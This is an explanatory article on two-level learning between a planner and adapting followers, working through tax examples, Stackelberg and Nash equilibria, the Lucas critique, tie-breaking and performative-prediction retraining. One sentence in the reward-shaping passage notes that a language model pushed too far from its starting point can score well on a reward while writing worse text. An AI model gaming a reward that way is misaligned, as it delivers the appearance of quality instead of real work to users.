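# Two-level learning between a planner and self-interested followers: why the planner's reward keeps shifting and how to train through it

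## What a planner and its followers are, and why the best behaviour keeps changing

Two-level learning is a problem in machine learning and economics in which one actor, the planner, sets rules and other actors, the followers, learn to do well under them. Each follower pursues its own reward, which may have little to do with what the planner wants. For example, a government that sets income tax is a planner, and its taxpayers are followers. Each side changes the other's problem as it learns. A new tax rate changes how much work is worth doing, and once people change how much they work, the tax no longer raises the same amount as when it was introduced.

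Taxation is one of several settings with a planner and followers. *LLM Economist* (2025) treats it as a repeated game in which a planner built on a language model proposes a yearly tax schedule and simulated workers decide how much to work. On online platforms, rules about visibility and access take the place of the tax, and *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) describes creators and sellers shifting toward whatever a new rule rewards. In reward design for AI agents, the planner is whoever chooses the reward, and the follower is the model that has to maximise it.

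### Policies, rewards and learning by trial

A *policy* is a rule that maps what an actor observes to what it does. A tax schedule is a policy in both this sense and the political one. The *reward* is the number an actor tries to maximise, such as a worker's income minus effort, or the money a tax office collects. A follower's *best response* is the behaviour that gives it the highest reward, given the planner's policy and what the other followers are doing.

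*Reinforcement learning* finds such behaviour by trial and error. The learner tries an action, receives a reward, and becomes a little more likely to repeat actions that brought high rewards. It must also keep trying actions that look worse, in case one of them turns out better (exploration). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts this method, which needs only samples of what happened, with dynamic programming, an older technique that needs a full description of the reward and the environment.

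That suits a planner, because a planner rarely knows its followers' rewards. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) simulates an economy in which the planner can see workers trade but cannot see how skilled they are. The planner and workers each have a neural network that gives a probability to every available action. They sample their actions from these probabilities, and training adjusts the networks as experience comes in.

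### A worker and a tax rate

The smallest case that still shows the problem has one worker and one tax rate. The worker chooses hours *h*, and each unit of hours earns one unit of income. The planner takes a share *t* of that income, so the worker keeps (1 − *t*)*h*. Work is also tiring, at a cost of *h*²/2, which makes each further hour harder than the one before. The worker's reward is therefore

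(1 − *t*)*h* − *h*²/2.

At *h* hours, a little more work earns the worker 1 − *t* per unit and costs *h* per unit, because the slope of *h*²/2 is *h*. The worker gains by working more as long as *h* is below 1 − *t* and loses by going beyond it, so the best response is *h* = 1 − *t*. With no tax, the worker puts in one unit of hours. The planner's only aim is revenue, *t* times *h*, which is crude for a government but keeps the calculations short.

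Suppose the tax rate is 0.2. The worker does best by working 0.8 hours, and the planner collects 0.16. The planner then raises the rate to 0.5. On the first day the worker still works 0.8 hours out of habit, and revenue jumps to 0.40. But working 0.8 hours now earns the worker a reward of only 0.08, while working 0.5 hours would earn 0.125. The worker cuts back to 0.5 hours, and revenue drops to 0.25.

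| Tax rate | Hours | Worker's reward | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 (best response) | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 (old habit) | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (best response) | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The worker's *regret* is how much more it could have earned with the best alternative behaviour. Here it is 0.125 − 0.08 = 0.045, which gives the worker a reason to change. The planner eventually gained 0.09 from the higher rate, less than the 0.24 suggested by the first day's result.

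### Nash and Stackelberg equilibrium

Game theory has two standard answers to where the worker and the planner could settle, and in this example they lie far apart.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no actor gains by changing its own while the others stay fixed. If the worker puts in some hours and the planner treats them as fixed, revenue rises with the tax rate, so the planner's best rate is 1. The worker then keeps nothing and stops working. At *t* = 1 and *h* = 0, neither gains by changing, because the worker would tire itself for no pay and the planner would collect nothing at any rate. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it gives both the planner and the worker a reward of 0.

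A *Stackelberg equilibrium* is a planner policy that is best for the planner once followers have best-responded, together with those responses. The planner now counts on the worker choosing 1 − *t*, so it expects revenue of *t*(1 − *t*). That comes to 0.16 at a rate of 0.2, 0.24 at 0.4, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.24 again at 0.6. The best rate is 0.5, with 0.5 hours and revenue of 0.25. The expression *t*(1 − *t*) is the planner's *reduced objective*, its reward as a function of its own policy alone, measured after the followers have adapted. (Mathematicians call a problem of this shape bilevel, since one optimisation sits inside another.)

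The revenue-maximising tax rate of one half is specific to this worker. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) estimated how its simulated workers reacted to tax using a common formula, in which income equals untaxed income multiplied by (1 − *t*) raised to some power. The power is the elasticity, a measure of how strongly income responds to the share people keep. The worker above has an elasticity of 1. Under the same formula, a worker with an elasticity of 0.5 would still work about 0.71 hours at a tax rate of 0.5, and the revenue-maximising rate would be two thirds. A planner that knows workers will respond to tax but misjudges how strongly will therefore pick the wrong rate.

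Unlike the Nash outcome, the Stackelberg outcome also requires *commitment*, the planner's ability to announce a policy and keep to it after the followers have acted. With the worker settled at 0.5 hours, the planner could raise the rate to 0.6 and collect 0.30 until the worker adjusted, after which revenue would fall to 0.24. A planner that takes such short-term gains whenever it can drifts toward the Nash outcome.

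An online marketplace faces much the same temptation when a seller's new product succeeds, since it can sell a copy. *Understanding Strategic Platform Entry and Seller Exploration* (Seo, Wang and Parkes, 2026) models a platform that commits in advance to how long it will wait before entering. Sellers pay to find out whether a new product will sell. The model makes the harsh assumption that the platform takes all of a product's earnings once it enters, so a short wait leaves sellers little reason to try anything risky. In simulated markets with specialised sellers, early entry drove the sellers out of their niches and into safer products. A platform that looked ahead did better for itself by committing to wait.

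A planner that anticipates how followers will respond may also choose a policy that looks wrong at face value. For example, developers who train a language model on a reward usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the original gives a politically slanted answer nine times in ten and a neutral one otherwise, and the user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if the planner uses those values as the reward, the neutral answer rises to only 23 per cent and the user gets 1.23 on average. Rewards of 0 and 3 exaggerate the user's preference, but they raise the neutral answer to 69 per cent and the user's average to 1.69. The planner can exaggerate only so far, because a model that moves too far from its starting point can score well on the reward while writing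 worse text.

### How experience goes out of date

In the arithmetic above, we assumed the best response was known. A learner has to find it, which is harder when the policy keeps changing.

Suppose the worker learns by trial and error while the tax rate is 0.2. It tries 0.8 hours and gets 0.32, tries 0.5 hours and gets 0.275, and correctly concludes that 0.8 is better. Then the rate rises to 0.5. The same two choices now give 0.08 and 0.125, so 0.5 hours is better and the worker's earlier results favour the wrong choice, even though its abilities and tastes haven't changed. As Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2020, "past optimal behavior might not be optimal at later times".

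The planner's records also become outdated. It tried a rate of 0.5 and got revenue of 0.40, but when it later tried the same rate, it got 0.25. If it averages its experience, its revenue estimate for that rate will fall somewhere in between, depending on how quickly the worker happened to adapt. Researchers call a learning problem *non-stationary* when its rewards or dynamics change during learning. According to Rawat, the problem here is non-stationary for each side because of the other side's policy.

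Much of the best-known work in reinforcement learning did not have to deal with a changing reward. Zheng and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, which learned the board game Go under a fixed reward, since what counts as a win stays the same however well the program plays. A worker's reward, by contrast, changes when the planner changes the tax rate. Exploration makes learning harder still, because a planner that is still learning tries out rates more or less at random, and a worker can easily mistake those trials for noise in the environment. With many followers, each one's experiments also disturb the others.

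Training the planner alone while the followers' behaviour is held fixed works badly in the example, though it may seem simpler. Against a worker frozen at 0.8 hours, the planner would learn to set the rate at 1 and expect revenue of 0.8. A real worker would then stop working, and the planner would collect nothing. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that training a planner on fixed followers is of little use, since the welfare it appears to achieve ignores how they would react.

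### Where the problem comes from

The leader and the follower were originally firms. *Market Structure and Equilibrium* (von Stackelberg, 2011), the English translation of a 1934 German book, describes a market in which one firm moves first and the others respond. A simple example shows how moving first can raise a firm's profit. Two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If both choose at once, each makes one third and earns 0.111. If one firm commits to making one half before the other chooses, the other's best response is one quarter, and the leader earns 0.125 while the follower earns 0.0625. Commitment matters here, as it does for the tax, because once the follower has settled on one quarter, the leader would prefer to cut back to three eighths. A follower that expected this cut would not have settled on one quarter.

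Economists who advised governments had to predict how followers would respond to a policy. By the 1970s they had large statistical models fitted to past data, and they tested a proposed policy by feeding it into the model while keeping the estimated behaviour fixed. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that this could not work. The behaviour in the model consists of people's best decisions under the old policy, and when the policy changes, those decisions change and so does the model. This argument became known as the Lucas critique. For example, an economist with twenty years of data on the worker above, all at a tax rate of 0.2, would have seen 0.8 hours of work every year. A model based on those hours would fit the past data perfectly, but its revenue forecast of 0.40 at a tax rate of 0.5 would be 0.15 too high.

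Lucas calculated the effect of an investment tax credit, under which a government refunds part of the cost of new equipment. Existing estimates assumed that firms would treat any credit as permanent. But a credit meant to fight a recession is temporary, and firms that know this buy equipment earlier to get it. Using a yearly cost of capital of 14 per cent and depreciation of 15 per cent, Lucas found that a frequent, short-lived credit would change the amount of equipment firms want by about seven times as much as the standard method implied. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the ratio was about 4.5. These figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year. Lucas expected more realistic delays to lower the ratio somewhat, but the standard estimate would still be several times too small.

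Lucas accepted that the same models did well at short-term forecasting. His critique concerned their use in predicting responses to a change in policy. For that, an economist needs to know behaviour as a function of the policy, which for the worker means knowing *h* = 1 − *t* and not just *h* = 0.8. Lucas thought there was some hope of estimating that function when policy follows a rule that people know and understand, and very little when policy changes repeatedly take them by surprise. Such a rule is close to the commitment that a Stackelberg planner needs, though Lucas came to it from the problem of forecasting.

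Auction designers avoid this difficulty by looking for rules under which honest bidding is always a bidder's best choice, so nobody has to learn how bidders will behave. The same approach doesn't work for taxes, because the best number of hours to work depends on the tax rate. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) studies a problem of this harder kind, in which a planning agent gives other learners extra rewards and punishments so that they will cooperate. The planning agent is meant to raise total welfare, which depends directly on what the other learners do but not on the planning agent's own settings. It can influence their behaviour only through what they learn, which makes the right incentives hard to find with ordinary reinforcement learning.

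In their 2020 tax experiments, Zheng and colleagues applied deep reinforcement learning to the problem and described it as two levels learning together. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021) extended the idea to federal subsidies and the US states that receive them. It attributed the difficulty to the same cause, which is that a change in one actor's policy can change the whole shape of the others' reward.

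In the 2022 version of their work, Zheng and colleagues write that their framework avoids the Lucas critique because its workers adapt along with the policy. That is true inside the simulation. A forecast for real taxpayers would also require the simulated workers to adapt the way people do, and learning by trial and error in a small artificial economy does not guarantee that. Zheng and colleagues write that they do not intend their conclusions for use in the real world.

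## Decide what the planner is to maximise

The designer of a planner has to choose its reward, and then which follower behaviour to measure that reward against. The worker example used revenue to keep the arithmetic short, but few governments would want to maximise only revenue. The planner in *LLM Economist* instead maximises welfare, calculated by dividing each worker's utility by their income and adding up the results, so a gain to a poor worker counts for more. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study a planner that pays followers to change their behaviour. They subtract a multiple of the payments' cost from its reward, so that the planner has a reason to keep that cost down.

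The designer also has to decide whether to count what the planner earns while followers are still adjusting. The reduced objective leaves it out.

### The bilevel problem

Write θ for the planner's policy and *g* for the follower's. The planner's reward is *J*(θ, *g*) and the follower's is *F*(θ, *g*). With one follower, the problem is:

maximise *J*(θ, *g*\*(θ)) over θ,

where *g*\*(θ) is the *g* that maximises *F*(θ, *g*).

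*Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) uses this form for reinforcement learning, where both rewards add up over a sequence of decisions. In the tax example, θ is the rate *t*, *g* is the hours *h*, *J* is *th*, and *F* is (1 − *t*)*h* − *h*²/2. The reduced objective is *t*(1 − *t*), as before.

*Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (Salas, 2025) points out that the inner problem may be only the planner's model of the follower. The solution is then the best policy for the modelled follower, and it suits the real follower only to the extent that the model is accurate.

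With several followers, each one's best behaviour may depend on what the others do. The inner solution is then a Nash equilibrium *g*₁, …, *g*ₙ among the followers under the current θ. The planner still moves first and tries to choose a θ that leads to a good equilibrium. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) extends the one-follower problem to several followers in this way. Wei and colleagues take an easier case in which no follower's action affects another follower, so the inner problem splits into *n* separate ones. The planner's reward still depends on what all the followers do together.

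### Three meanings of a shifting reward

Researchers who say that the reward shifts in these problems can mean different things, and only some of them make the planner's goal move.

*The followers' rewards change when the planner moves.* A new tax rate immediately changes the worker's reward for each number of hours, before anyone has learned anything.

*The planner's measured reward changes while the followers adapt.* The tax stayed at 0.5 after rising from 0.2, but revenue fell from 0.40 to 0.25. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) describes the general case, in which an actor's expected return changes because other actors have updated their policies, even though its own policy and the environment stay fixed. In *LLM Economist*, workers' utility moved by more than 2,000 units a step just after a tax change, and the movements took about 120 steps to shrink to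 noise.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that the harder a policy exploits patterns in past data, the faster other actors adapt and make those patterns obsolete. The worker's incentives fit this. If the worker keeps to its old 0.8 hours, its regret at a new rate *t* is (*t* − 0.2)²/2, which is 0.045 at a rate of 0.5 and 0.32 at a rate of 1. The rise from 0.2 to 1 is a bit under three times as large as the rise from 0.2 to 0.5, but it gives the worker about seven times as much reason to change.

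*The reduced objective can stay the same while the worker adjusts.* The curve *t*(1 − *t*) equals 0.25 at a rate of 0.5 before, during and after the adjustment, so the planner has a fixed target even while its measurements change.

The target stays fixed only if the followers' response is unique and depends only on the current policy. Kusaka and colleagues get a unique response by giving the follower an *entropy bonus*, a small extra reward for behaving unpredictably. Dependence on the past is harder to remove. If the worker leaves the trade for good once the tax passes 0.6, a rate of 0.5 brings in 0.25 for a planner that has never gone above 0.6 and nothing for one that has. Revenue then depends on past rates as well as the current rate *t*.

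*LLM Economist* calls the optimal tax rate a "moving target" because workers' elasticity changes when tax rates do. In that case, only the estimate of the optimal rate moves. For example, a worker with a different cost of effort might have the best response 1 − *t*². At a rate of 0.2, the worker's elasticity is one third, and the standard revenue formula, 1/(1 + elasticity), gives a rate of 0.75. At 0.75, the elasticity is 0.86 and the formula gives 0.54. Repeating the calculation gives 0.59, and further repeats settle near 0.58. The revenue curve, *t*(1 − *t*²), stays the same throughout, with its peak at 0.58.

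### The slope with hours frozen and with the response included

Many learners improve a policy by finding which small change would raise the reward and taking a step in that direction. In the worker example, revenue is *th*. If the planner treats hours as fixed, the slope of revenue with respect to the rate is *h*, since a higher rate brings in more on each hour worked.

But hours depend on the rate, and including this adds a term:

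slope = *h* + *t* × (change in *h* per unit of *t*).

Since the worker's best response is 1 − *t*, the change is −1 and the full slope is *h* − *t*.

| Tax rate | Hours after adapting | Slope with hours frozen (*h*) | Full slope (*h* − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.8 |

The frozen slope is positive at every rate below 1, so a planner that follows it keeps raising the tax. After each increase the worker adapts, and the slope is smaller but still positive. The planner ends up at a rate of 1 with nobody working, which is the Nash equilibrium. Giving the worker more time to adapt between steps doesn't help, because the planner still ignores how the worker will respond to the next step. The planner could avoid this mistake by comparing settled revenue at two rates, since both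 figures include the worker's response.

Economists have long split the effect of a tax rise in the same way. Diamond and Saez weigh the mechanical gain in revenue against the revenue lost when people earn less. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) identifies the response term as the difference between a planner that moves first and a player that moves at the same time as everyone else. To compute this term exactly, a planner needs to know the curvature of the follower's reward. It seldom does, so it usually has to estimate the term from behaviour.

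How much harm the frozen slope does depends on what the planner maximises. If the planner maximises only the worker's own reward, the frozen slope is correct, because the worker has already chosen the best hours for itself and a small change in them makes almost no difference to its reward. If the planner maximises the worker's reward plus revenue, the frozen slope is zero at every tax rate, because it treats the tax as only a transfer from worker to planner. The full slope is −*t*, because the tax also discourages work that was worth doing. The best rate for this planner is zero, but following the frozen slope would not move it there.

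### When a follower is indifferent

Suppose the worker must now work either one full unit of hours or none, with the same effort cost of one half. Working is worth 1 − *t* − 1/2 to the worker, who takes the job when the tax rate is below one half and refuses it when the rate is above. Revenue rises toward 0.5 as the rate approaches one half, and is zero above it. At exactly one half the worker is indifferent, so revenue could be 0.5 or zero.

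Salas calls the bilevel problem ill-posed in such cases until the designer adds a rule for ties. In a *strong* Stackelberg equilibrium, an indifferent follower chooses what is best for the planner, while in a *weak* one it chooses what is worst. The weak version may have no best policy. Here, a rate of 0.499 is better than 0.49, and the planner can always do better by moving closer to one half without reaching it.

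A designer can adopt the strong version without noticing. Wei and colleagues' algorithm searches over the payments and the followers' policies together, requiring only that each follower's policy be optimal for that follower. When a follower has several optimal policies, such a search picks the one that is best for the planner. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this and say it suits followers who are willing to help the planner.

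Ties matter less with many different followers than with one follower or many who are alike. If a large population of these all-or-nothing workers has effort costs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share that works is 1 − *t* and revenue per head is *t*(1 − *t*), as with the original worker. Each worker's decision still jumps, but at a different tax rate from the others'.

### When the best value lies on a jump

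Garrido-Merchán gives an example where the jump cannot be missed. The planner chooses A or B, and the follower chooses X or Y. The follower earns 1 for answering A with X or B with Y, and nothing otherwise. The planner's rewards are:

| | Follower plays X | Follower plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Planner plays A | 2 | 4 |
| Planner plays B | 1 | 3 |

A is better for the planner whatever the follower does. If both choose at once, the planner plays A, the follower answers with X, and the planner earns 2. If the planner instead commits to playing A with probability *p*, the follower gets *p* from X and 1 − *p* from Y, so it prefers Y when *p* is below 1/2. The planner then earns 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*. Above 1/2, the follower switches to X and the planner earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. The planner's best value is 3.5, at *p* = 1/2, where the follower is indifferent. The planner gets this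 only if the follower plays Y, and gets 1.5 if the follower plays X.

Gradient ascent does badly here because the gradient is 1 on both sides of the jump. A learner that starts at *p* = 0.42 and moves 0.05 at a time goes to 0.47 and then 0.52, and its reward falls from 3.47 to 1.52. The gradient is still positive, so the learner continues to *p* = 1 and earns 2, the Nash result. Including the follower's response in the gradient makes no difference, because on either side of the jump a small change in *p* doesn't change what the follower does.

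An entropy bonus replaces the jump with a steep but continuous slope. The follower then plays Y with a probability that falls smoothly as *p* rises, and a larger weight on the bonus makes the fall more gradual. With a weight of 0.1, the planner's best choice is *p* = 0.32, for a reward of 3.27. With a weight of 0.01, it is *p* = 0.47, for 3.47. But with the smaller weight, the slope of the planner's reward at *p* = 1/2 is −99, and a learner that starts at 0.6 still moves in the wrong direction, to *p* = 1. In experiments by Kusaka and colleagues, sharp reward landscapes similarly trapped even a planner that knew the follower's true reward. Using the bonus also means assuming how random the follower is. If the real follower is less random than the model, the planner sets *p* lower than it needs to and loses reward. If the real follower is more random, the planner sets *p* too close to 1/2.

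A small error about the follower's payoffs can greatly reduce the planner's reward for the same reason. Suppose the follower earns 0.95 rather than 1 for answering B with Y. It then switches at *p* = 0.487. A planner that plays *p* = 0.49, thinking it has left a small margin, expects 3.49 but gets 1.49.

Followers may also fall slightly short of their best response. If the follower can also randomise and may settle for anything within 0.01 of the most it could earn, the planner's guaranteed reward is much lower near the tie.

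| Planner's *p* | Reward if the follower responds exactly | Lowest reward if it is within 0.01 of its best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| 0.40 | 3.40 | 3.30 |
| 0.45 | 3.45 | 3.25 |
| 0.49 | 3.49 | 2.49 |
| 0.50 | 3.50 or 1.50 | 1.50 |

The safest choice is 0.40, some way back from the edge. Salas proves that allowing for near-best responses in this way can also give the weak version a best policy where it had none if, among other conditions, the follower's problem is smooth and strictly convex. *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (2023) also plans against the worst near-best response, and includes a game in which the strong-equilibrium policy gets 0.25 less than a robust planner could.

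Von Stengel and Zamir (2004) showed in *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* that for almost all finite games, the planner's value doesn't depend on how ties break. In the example, the planner can play *p* = 0.499 and get 3.499 without needing a tie to break in its favour. People often cite this result as a reason to assume the strong version. But the best policy is much less secure than its value. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that in almost all finite games, the best policy either doesn't randomise and is safe from ties, or randomises and sits on a tie that could hurt the planner. The drop in the planner's payoff when that tie breaks badly is usually not small. If payoffs are drawn at random from a wide range, the chance that the best policy is randomised and has a drop below some fixed size shrinks in inverse proportion to the width of the range.

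"Almost all" here means games with payoffs drawn from a continuous distribution, and real payoffs may contain exact equalities that such draws never produce. The result still matters for security work. Bulinski and colleagues list airport checks and coast guard patrols among the uses of Stackelberg models. In those uses, the planner randomises so that an attacker cannot predict where the guards will be.

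### When several followers have more than one equilibrium

A single follower loses nothing by breaking a tie in the planner's favour, but with several followers, the equilibrium the planner likes best may be worse for all of them than another equilibrium. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (Li, Zhang and Zhu, 2026) gives a game in which two followers each choose 0 or 1 and earn something only if they match. The planner loses the total amount they earn.

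| Planner's policy | Both followers choose 0 | Both followers choose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Each earns 2, planner gets −4 | Each earns 3, planner gets −6 |
| 1 | Each earns 1, planner gets −2 | Each earns 100, planner gets −200 |

Both columns are equilibria under either policy. An optimistic planner picks policy 1 because it hopes for −2. But the followers would much rather earn 100 each than 1, so the planner ends up with −200. A cautious planner picks policy 0 and can do no worse than −6. However, a planner that always assumes the worst equilibrium may pass up policies that would have worked well with the equilibrium its followers actually play.

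Even when the followers' game has only one equilibrium, the planner may earn much less than it would at that equilibrium. In another of Li and colleagues' games, two followers choose effort levels *a* and *b*, and each earns *a*/(1 + *a*) times *b*/(1 + *b*). If both choose zero, neither gains by changing alone. This is the only exact equilibrium, because once one follower makes any effort, the other always gains a little from making more. When both followers make no effort, the planner's best reward is 4. When both make a very large effort, the planner's best reward is only about 1, while each follower earns nearly 1 and has almost nothing left to gain. Followers who stop learning when the remaining gains are tiny could easily end up there, earning far more than they would at the exact equilibrium.

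Stepping slightly away from a tie doesn't solve this. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (Cianchi, Sanjab and Grammatico, 2026) studies games in which followers typically have many equilibria under every policy, so no nearby policy has only one. In its small example, a planner takes slope steps while two followers pick from a line of equilibria. When the followers' pick keeps wandering, the planner's policy never settles. When the followers pick by a fixed rule but the planner ignores how the result depends on its policy, the policy settles in the wrong place, which is the frozen-slope mistake again. The planner reaches the best policy only when it takes the rule into account.

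Cianchi and colleagues have the planner select the equilibrium by adding a small incentive to the followers' rewards that makes one equilibrium better than the rest. The planner then gradually shrinks the incentive toward zero. They tested this in a simulated energy community whose members trade electricity with each other. The planner doesn't need to know the followers' rewards, but it must be able to change them, which not every planner can do.

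### Whether followers can see the policy

All of this assumes that followers respond to the policy the planner has actually chosen. Garrido-Merchán points out that a planner whose policy the follower cannot observe is not really a leader. In the game with A and B, an unobserved planner would do best to play A every time. A follower that knows this plays X, and the planner is back to earning 2. (A planner that can change its mind after the follower has acted loses its advantage in much the same way.)

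In some setups, followers see only part of the planner's policy. Each worker in *LLM Economist* observes the tax rate on its own income, the rebate it receives and some recent history. A worker with only that information would have to move into another tax bracket to learn its rate.

A randomised policy is even harder to observe, because the follower sees actions and not probabilities. Suppose the follower watches the planner act 100 times and takes the frequencies it saw as the true ones. If *p* is 0.45, it will see A more than 50 times in about 13 per cent of cases and wrongly switch to X, which lowers the planner's average reward from 3.45 to about 3.18. If *p* is 0.40, the mistake happens less than 2 per cent of the time and the average is about 3.37. A planner whose followers must learn its policy by watching should therefore keep *p* further from the point where they switch than a planner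 that can publish its policy.

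## Retrain on the latest behaviour, and when that settles

The simplest way to train a planner ignores the response term. The planner observes what followers did last, finds the policy that would be best if they kept doing it, and applies that policy. Once they have adapted, it repeats the process with their new behaviour. Organisations that refit a predictive model whenever their data drift already do this, usually without thinking of the people in the data as followers.

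With the original tax, retraining would jump to the Nash rate of 1. Most planners have some reason to avoid extremes, so suppose the tax also costs *ct*²/2 to administer. The planner's reward is now *th* − *ct*²/2. With hours fixed, the slope of this reward in *t* is *h* − *ct*, so the best rate is *h*/*c*, or 1 if *h*/*c* exceeds 1. The worker then adapts to 1 − *t* hours. Each round of retraining therefore moves the rate from *t* to (1 − *t*)/*c*, capped at 1.

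| Round | Rate when *c* = 2 | Rate when *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.325 | 0 |

With *c* = 2, each round of retraining halves the rate's distance from 1/3. When the rate is 1/3, the worker puts in 2/3 of an hour, and the best rate for 2/3 of an hour is 1/3, so retraining no longer changes it.

With *c* = 0.5, the planner sets the rate at 1 and the worker stops working. The planner then drops the rate to 0, since there is nothing to tax and the tax still costs money to run. The worker goes back to a full hour, the planner returns the rate to 1, and the cycle repeats forever. Retraining from a rate of exactly 2/3 would give 2/3 again, but starting close to it doesn't prevent the cycle. From 0.66, retraining gives 0.68, 0.64, 0.72, 0.56, 0.88 and 0.24, and then alternates between 1 and 0.

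### How strongly followers may react

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when retraining settles for predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank's model corresponds to the planner's policy, and the customers correspond to the followers.

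Whether retraining settles depends on three numbers. The *sensitivity* ε is the most that behaviour can move for each unit of change in the policy. For the worker it is 1, because hours fall by as much as the tax rate rises. For a whole population, Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement as the smallest average distance people's data would have to shift to turn the old distribution into the new one. The second, β, is how much the slope of the planner's reward changes for each unit of change in behaviour. The slope is *h* − *ct*, so β is also 1. The third, γ, is the curvature of the planner's reward, meaning how fast the slope falls as the policy changes with behaviour held fixed. Here it is *c*.

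Suppose two policies are a distance *x* apart. The behaviour they lead to differs by at most ε*x*, so the planner's slopes differ by at most βε*x*. The curvature then limits the distance between the next two policies to βε*x*/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies distances by at most

ρ = εβ/γ.

If ρ is below 1, retraining converges to a single policy from any starting point. In the tax example ρ is 1/*c*, so the administrative cost *c* has to be above 1. Perdomo and colleagues' original theorem also requires β to limit how fast the slope changes with the policy itself, so *c* = 2 would fall just outside its guarantee. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the version used here.

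Convergence can be slow when ρ is close to 1. Reducing the distance to 1% of its starting value takes 7 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 44 at 0.9 and 459 at 0.99. If each round means changing a real tax and waiting for people to adjust, even 44 rounds are too many.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is dropped. If the planner's reward has no curvature, as with the original tax, even a tiny sensitivity can make the policy swing between extremes forever. These are worst cases, though, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) says only that retraining has no guarantee outside the conditions, not that it fails.

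Perdomo and colleagues' experiment illustrates the difference. They took credit records for 18,357 people and simulated a bank that predicts who will default. Applicants could alter three of their ten features, such as how many credit lines they had open, to look like a better risk. When the features were hard to alter, retraining settled within a few rounds, but when they were easy enough to alter, the bank's model never settled. A variant that takes one gradient step per round also converged when the features were hard to alter, although the theorem for that variant covers none of the cases they ran.

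Followers whose behaviour jumps are a more serious problem, because no finite sensitivity describes them. With *c* = 1.5, retraining would settle at a rate of 0.4 for the original worker. The all-or-nothing worker refuses any tax above one half, so when retraining sets the rate at 0.67, the worker stops working. Retraining then drops the rate to 0, the worker returns, and the cycle repeats. Jumps are common when people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of doctors who treat every patient whose predicted risk is above some level.

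### A stable policy can still be the wrong one

Perdomo and colleagues call a policy *stable* if it is the best policy for the behaviour it induces, and *optimal* if no other policy does better when each is judged after followers respond to it. Retraining searches for a stable policy. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) matches stable policies to Nash equilibria and optimal ones to Stackelberg equilibria.

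In the tax example the stable rate is 1/(1 + *c*) and the optimal rate is 1/(2 + *c*).

| Cost *c* | ρ | Retraining from 0.2 | Stable rate | Reward at stable rate | Optimal rate | Reward at optimal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | settles | 0.091 | 0.041 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.5 | settles | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
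| 0.5 | 2 | alternates between 1 and 0 | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Leaving out the response term always makes the stable rate too high. The planner loses a share 1/(1 + *c*)² of the reward, which is 11 per cent at *c* = 2 and less than 1 per cent at *c* = 10.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal policies are never further apart than 2*L*ε/γ, where *L* is the most that the planner's reward can change for each unit of change in behaviour. At *c* = 2 this limit is 1, the full range of possible tax rates, while the true distance is 0.083. The formula is more useful for showing that the gap closes as followers become less sensitive or the planner's reward becomes more curved than for estimating the gap's size. Little can be said in general when followers respond strongly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites earlier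 examples in which the stable policy is the worst one available.

### Ways to stop the cycle

One remedy is to add an artificial penalty during retraining, which increases the curvature. With *c* = 0.5 and a penalty of *t*²/2, ρ falls from 2 to 0.67 and the rate settles at 0.4. This rate is optimal because the penalty adds −*t* to the slope of the planner's reward, exactly the response term that retraining leaves out. A penalty nine times as large lowers the rate to 0.095 and the planner's true reward to 0.084, less than half the optimum. The right size depends on how strongly the worker responds, which retraining doesn't measure. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a penalty added only to force convergence may remove the equilibria worth finding.

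The planner can also retrain on data from every round, not just the latest. With *c* = 0.5 and a start at 0.2, choosing the best rate for the worker's average hours so far gives 1, then 0.8, then 0.667, where it stays. This removes the cycle, but the reward is 0.111 when 0.2 was available. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that reusing data from earlier rounds can give faster convergence than is possible with the latest data alone. Convergence also improved in its experiments.

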